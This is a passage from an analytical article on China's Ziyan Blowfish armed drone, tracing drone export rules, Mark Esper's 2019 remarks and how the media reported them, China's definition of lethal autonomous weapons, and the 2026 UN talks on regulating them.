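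The other reason is that the United States often refused to sell. Washington feared that buyers might copy the technology or use it against American troops, according to Ehret, and even Jordan, a close ally, could not get American drones. The UAE did buy Predators in 2013, but General Atomics, the manufacturer, had modified them so they could not carry weapons. The UAE then bought armed Wing Loongs from China. James Char, a specialist on the Chinese military, told Ehret that the American rules had created an opportunity for Beijing and that China's prices had helped.

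These reasons explain less about the Blowfish, because the United States was most reluctant to sell large, long-range drones, and the accounts of Ziyan's sales don't include a price to compare. Wu's pitch to Ehret was that the Middle East had "a real need for military drones" and that Ziyan would fit whatever weapon a customer wanted.

American policy has since loosened considerably. Much of the old reluctance came from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a 1987 agreement that now has 35 members. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* explains that the agreement's strictest category covers missiles and drones that can fly at least 300 km and carry at least 500 kg. Members are supposed to start from a "strong presumption of denial" when a country asks to buy one.

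The first Trump administration relaxed some of its drone rules in April 2018, citing competition from Chinese "knockoffs". In 2020 it reinterpreted the MTCR to allow more sales of certain drones slower than 800 km/h, including the Predator and Reaper. The larger change came on 15 September 2025, when the State Department announced it would review exports of advanced drones much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter jets, according to the National Law Review. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reported that this made it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. The Commerce Department eased its own controls in 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls Alongside President's New Tariffs* (2026).

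Chinese drones still appeal to buyers in the Gulf. Al-Monitor judged in June 2026 that they were still cheaper, quicker to obtain and subject to fewer conditions on their use. It also cited reports of a $5 billion deal to build about 48 Wing Loong-3 drones a year in Jeddah, though neither the Chinese nor the Saudi government had confirmed it.

### Export rules for small armed drones

The Blowfish falls far below both MTCR thresholds. Its 15 kg payload is 3 per cent of the 500 kg threshold, and an unloaded A3 Max could cover about 81 km, roughly a quarter of the 300 km threshold. The Wing Loong II easily exceeds the range threshold, but Madhavan gives its payload as 480 kg, just under the limit. A drone must meet both thresholds to fall into the strictest category, so even China's best-known armed export may fall outside it. In any case, China is not a member of the regime.

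The two thresholds do not depend on autonomy. The drafters were worried about missiles and aircraft that could deliver a heavy warhead over a long distance. A Blowfish that chose its own targets would be no closer to the limits than one flown by remote control.

Chinese law is more relevant to Ziyan. Under the Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, only companies with state approval may export military products, and they need a licence for it. A helicopter drone sold with a machine gun or a bomb rack would presumably count as a military product, whatever its size. Similar rules existed before 2020 and may explain why a 2018 trade report from South Africa credited the Blowfish I to CATIC. A private manufacturer without its own approval would need a state trading firm to sell its weapons abroad.

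A Blowfish sold without weapons may instead fall under the rules for civilian drones. According to Madhavan, China's commerce ministry prohibited the export of civilian drones for military use in July 2024. Ziyan could therefore sell an unarmed A3 Max to a foreign surveying company, but it could not sell one as a civilian product to an army that planned to fit it with bombs. But a buyer can change its plans after delivery. Ukraine's army, for example, has turned many Mavic camera drones into weapons, even though their Chinese manufacturer, DJI, opposes military use of its products.

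## Esper's speech and the argument over autonomous weapons

On 5 November 2019, Mark Esper spoke at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had chartered. His main message was that the United States had to develop military AI before China and Russia did, and he spent two sentences on Chinese drones. According to the Pentagon's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, he said the Chinese government was already exporting "some of the most advanced military aerial drones to the Middle East" and preparing to export "its next generation stealth UAVs when those come online". He added that Chinese weapons manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including "the ability to conduct lethal ...".

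### Two claims and one headline

Esper said the Chinese government was exporting drones to the Middle East. This fits the large Wing Loong and CH drones well, but he did not mention autonomy in that claim. He separately said that "manufacturers" were selling drones advertised as autonomous, without naming a company, buyer or region. That claim would be true even if the advertising was false.

Defense One, an American defence news site, merged the two claims the same day in an article headlined "SecDef: China Is Exporting Killer Robots to the Mideast". The article began by saying that China was exporting drones "that it advertises as having lethal autonomy" to the region. The next sentence, like the headline, left out the advertising and said Esper had acknowledged sales of drones "capable of taking life with little or no human oversight". The article quoted both of Esper's sentences further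 down, so a careful reader could spot the difference.

Defense One also added an example that Esper had not given, Ziyan's Blowfish A3. It quoted the company's claim about autonomous combat missions, which CNAS had taken from the page for the A2. It then cited Gregory Allen's CNAS report on Ziyan's talks with Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. It did not mention the reported sale to the United Arab Emirates, which would have supported the headline better than the talks did. Esper had not said that such drones were reaching the Middle East, though Defense One may have been right about that if the sale went through.

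Other reporters were more cautious. Breaking Defense's *China Seeks AI Without Limits, Ethics* noted that Esper had clearly stressed the word "advertised", and took this as a sign that he was at least somewhat sceptical. But it also gave a reason to take the advertising seriously: a crude autonomous weapon is easier to build than a discriminating one. Software that recognises anything of human size and body temperature is much simpler than software that can tell a civilian from a soldier. A drone that fires without human approval also does not need a secure, long-range radio link. Ziyan has not advertised a Blowfish that fires so indiscriminately, but technology would not be the main obstacle to building one.

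FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, wrote that it was unclear which drone Esper meant, though media reports had pointed to the Blowfish A2. The outlet was less careful in its opening sentence, where it described China as exporting drones to the Middle East "which are capable of launching autonomous attacks".

In April 2020, Kania wrote that Esper "may have had in mind" a Ziyan system. She added in a note that nobody could confirm the system's capabilities beyond the company's own marketing. Her paraphrase of the speech, which cited Defense One, kept the word "advertised" but said the manufacturers were selling these drones to the Middle East. Esper had named that region only when discussing the Chinese government's exports, so her research paper repeated part of the news article's merged claim.

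### The probable source of Esper's wording

Esper's remarks closely resemble passages in the report that Allen had published nine months earlier.

| Subject | Allen, February 2019 | Esper, November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Exports to the Middle East | "many of its most advanced military aerial drones" | "some of the most advanced military aerial drones" |
| Stealth drones | China will export them "when those are available" | China will export them "when those come online" |
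| Autonomous drones | "Chinese weapons manufacturers already are selling armed drones with significant amounts of combat autonomy" | "Chinese weapons manufacturers are selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy" |
| Submarines | "low-cost, long-range, autonomous, and unmanned submarines" | "low cost, long-range, autonomous and unmanned submarines" |

Esper and Allen made the three points about drones in the same order, although Esper mentioned the submarines before the drones and Allen after. Both men also described China's hope of "leapfrogging" American technology and quoted Xi Jinping on marching "in the front ranks" of AI research. The quotation is weaker evidence of a link, because Allen took it from a published translation that any speechwriter could have found.

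Allen had come even closer to Esper's phrase about autonomy in an interview with The Verge, a technology news site. He said the A2 was advertised as capable of "full autonomy all the way up to targeted strikes" (Vincent, 2019, *China is worried an AI arms race could lead to accidental war*). Esper also referred to advertising, "full autonomy" and "targeted strikes" in a single sentence.

In the website sentence that Allen quoted in his report, Ziyan wrote that the A2 "autonomously performs" certain missions, which leaves room for a person to choose the target. Allen's summary leaves much less room for that. The quoted sentence does not include the phrase "full autonomy." Ziyan may have used that phrase elsewhere, but Esper was probably repeating an analyst's description of an advertisement, not the advertisement itself.

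By November, Allen was working at the Pentagon. Defense One described him as chief of strategy and communications at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which Esper mentioned in the same speech. Allen or a colleague could easily have supplied the passage, or a speechwriter could have borrowed it from the published report. A common source is only an inference, however, because there appears to be no public record of who drafted the speech, and Esper's staff may have had intelligence that supported the same conclusion.

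If the inference is right, Esper relied on Allen, who had relied on Ziyan's website, so Esper's remark does not independently confirm what Allen had written. Defense One then used the website and Allen's report to illustrate Esper's remark. A reader could easily count all three as separate evidence, although they would all go back to one company's sales copy.

### Three arguments that use the case

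Esper used the Chinese drones to argue for developing military AI quickly. He said the first country to master AI would have a decisive battlefield advantage for many years, and added, "We have to get there first." He asked Congress for predictable funding and appealed to technology companies, some of which had doubts about working with the military. Ziyan's advertisement for a 38 kg helicopter is weak evidence for his argument because it reveals little about which country is ahead in military AI.

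Esper's vision of American AI was also similar to what Ziyan was selling. After the speech, he described a tank whose software would scan the horizon, distinguish civilian trucks from enemy vehicles, find the most immediate threat and turn the gun towards it. A "man in the loop" would then decide whether to fire. In Ziyan's account of its swarm, the helicopters also wait for an order before they attack. The tank's software might even have a larger role in choosing targets, because it ranks them, while the swarm flies to a target that somebody has apparently already designated.

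Kania was more concerned that such weapons would spread. She wrote that a growing number of new companies were advertising and exporting weapons "said to possess some level of autonomy", and that buyers could include armies with poor human rights records. Terrorist groups might also get the technology. The Islamic State group had already used DJI drones for surveillance and as improvised bombs. That example supports her worry about small Chinese drones in general, but it also shows that a terrorist group's drones can be dangerous without choosing their own targets.

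Kania's recommendations differ sharply from Esper's. She wanted the United States to keep investing in military innovation, but warned that publicity for new American programmes may have led China to step up its own efforts. She proposed talks with China on safety and testing, and agreements among arms exporters to keep autonomous weapons from non-state groups. Stop Killer Robots, which included the Blowfish in its 2021 list of examples, campaigns for a binding treaty. People who want the United States to move faster and people who want every country to accept limits have therefore both used the helicopter as an example.

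Allen used the case mainly to question China's diplomacy. In July 2018, Fu Ying, a senior Chinese legislator and former diplomat, called for cooperation to "preemptively prevent the threat of AI", and other officials told Allen they feared an arms race. Allen argued in his CNAS report that China's exports of increasingly autonomous weapons conflicted with this stated goal. He did not conclude that the officials were lying, since governments have often lamented arms races while taking part in them.

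Kania noted that only a month before Esper's speech, the Chinese delegation had told the United Nations that a legally binding agreement on "fully-autonomous lethal weapons" was necessary "to prevent automated killing by machines". If the Blowfish is such a weapon, China was allowing a company to sell what its diplomats wanted to ban, though China has its own definition of the term.

### China's five-part definition

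China defined a lethal autonomous weapon in a position paper for UN talks in April 2018, giving five characteristics that Kania lists. The table compares them with the Blowfish as Ziyan advertises it, including its swarm system.

| Characteristic | China's meaning | What Ziyan advertises | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon can kill | Machine guns, rockets and bombs | Yes, when armed |
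| Autonomy | Nobody intervenes or has control at any stage of the task | An operator launches the swarm, which attacks after it receives an order | No |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop the device once it has started | Operators can control the drones remotely | No, although a lost radio link might have the same effect |
| Indiscriminate effect | The device attacks regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | The swarm attacks a "designated target" | No |
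| Evolution | The device learns from its surroundings and gains abilities beyond human expectations | No such learning | No |

The Blowfish has only one of the five characteristics, and any armed drone would have that one. China appears to require all five, so even a much more autonomous Blowfish would fall outside its definition. If the drone searched a road by itself, picked out military trucks and attacked them with no possibility of recall, the US military would call it an autonomous weapon. China's definition would still exclude it, because it would attack only trucks and would not teach itself anything new.

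Allen called the definition "bizarrely narrow" and argued that a ban based on it would be both unnecessary and useless. He thought it let China win favourable publicity for supporting a ban while continuing to develop more autonomous weapons. Kania found it "perplexing yet revealing". She wrote that no army seems to want a weapon it cannot switch off, and that a weapon that attacks indiscriminately would already violate the laws of war, which require soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants. She suspected a deliberate strategy, but said that China's foreign ministry may instead have lacked a clear or agreed position, since the armed forces sometimes sideline it on these matters.

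These criticisms weaken the charge that China's exports contradict its diplomacy. Allen himself wrote that the definition allowed China to avoid hypocrisy. Kania also reports that the Chinese delegation spoke in 2018 of banning the "use" of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which is narrower than a ban on developing or selling them. Ziyan's sales are therefore consistent with China's position as worded. It is easier to argue that they conflict with its spirit, because officials who warn of an arms race are presumably worried about more than unstoppable, self-teaching weapons.

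In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. The unacceptable weapons had essentially the same five characteristics as before. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous as long as they remained under human control and people could suspend them at any time. Ziyan's swarm, as the company describes it, would probably count as acceptable.

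American policy does not ban autonomous weapons either, which makes it harder to single out China. Breaking Defense noted in its coverage of Esper's speech that the United States, like most major powers, had opposed a broad international ban. Kania listed Russia, Israel and France as other opponents of a ban, and found no clear evidence that the Chinese military was more eager than others to remove people from decisions.

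The United States had published a definition of autonomous weapons and a review process for its own forces, and Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent. China said it wanted a binding agreement, but on a definition that would exclude almost every real weapon.

### The UN talks in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument, but did not settle whether it would be binding.

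*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from Automated Decision Research, counted 76 states that supported the draft as a basis for negotiations by early September 2026, and 130 that supported a binding instrument in general. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the experts finished their work on 5 September by agreeing on a text that defined lethal autonomous weapons, though they did not publish it immediately.

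The parties met again in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with it. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that supporters agreed to replace "protocol" with "instrument", then accepted that the instrument might not be binding. At about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies gave a similar account of the outcome.

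The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They left open whether it would be legally binding. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

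Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists China among the countries that said they supported or were open to a new protocol. The United States remained reluctant, although it said that Xi and President Donald Trump had discussed the need for human control that same week. On the treaty itself, China's public position in 2026 was therefore closer to the campaigners' position than America's was.

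None of these accounts mentions Ziyan. The delegates had more pressing examples in reports of autonomous weapons from wars in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. But the Blowfish is still a useful test of what China's support would mean in practice. A new protocol that used China's own definition would not restrict the helicopter at all, though a definition closer to the American one might cover a version that selects its own targets.
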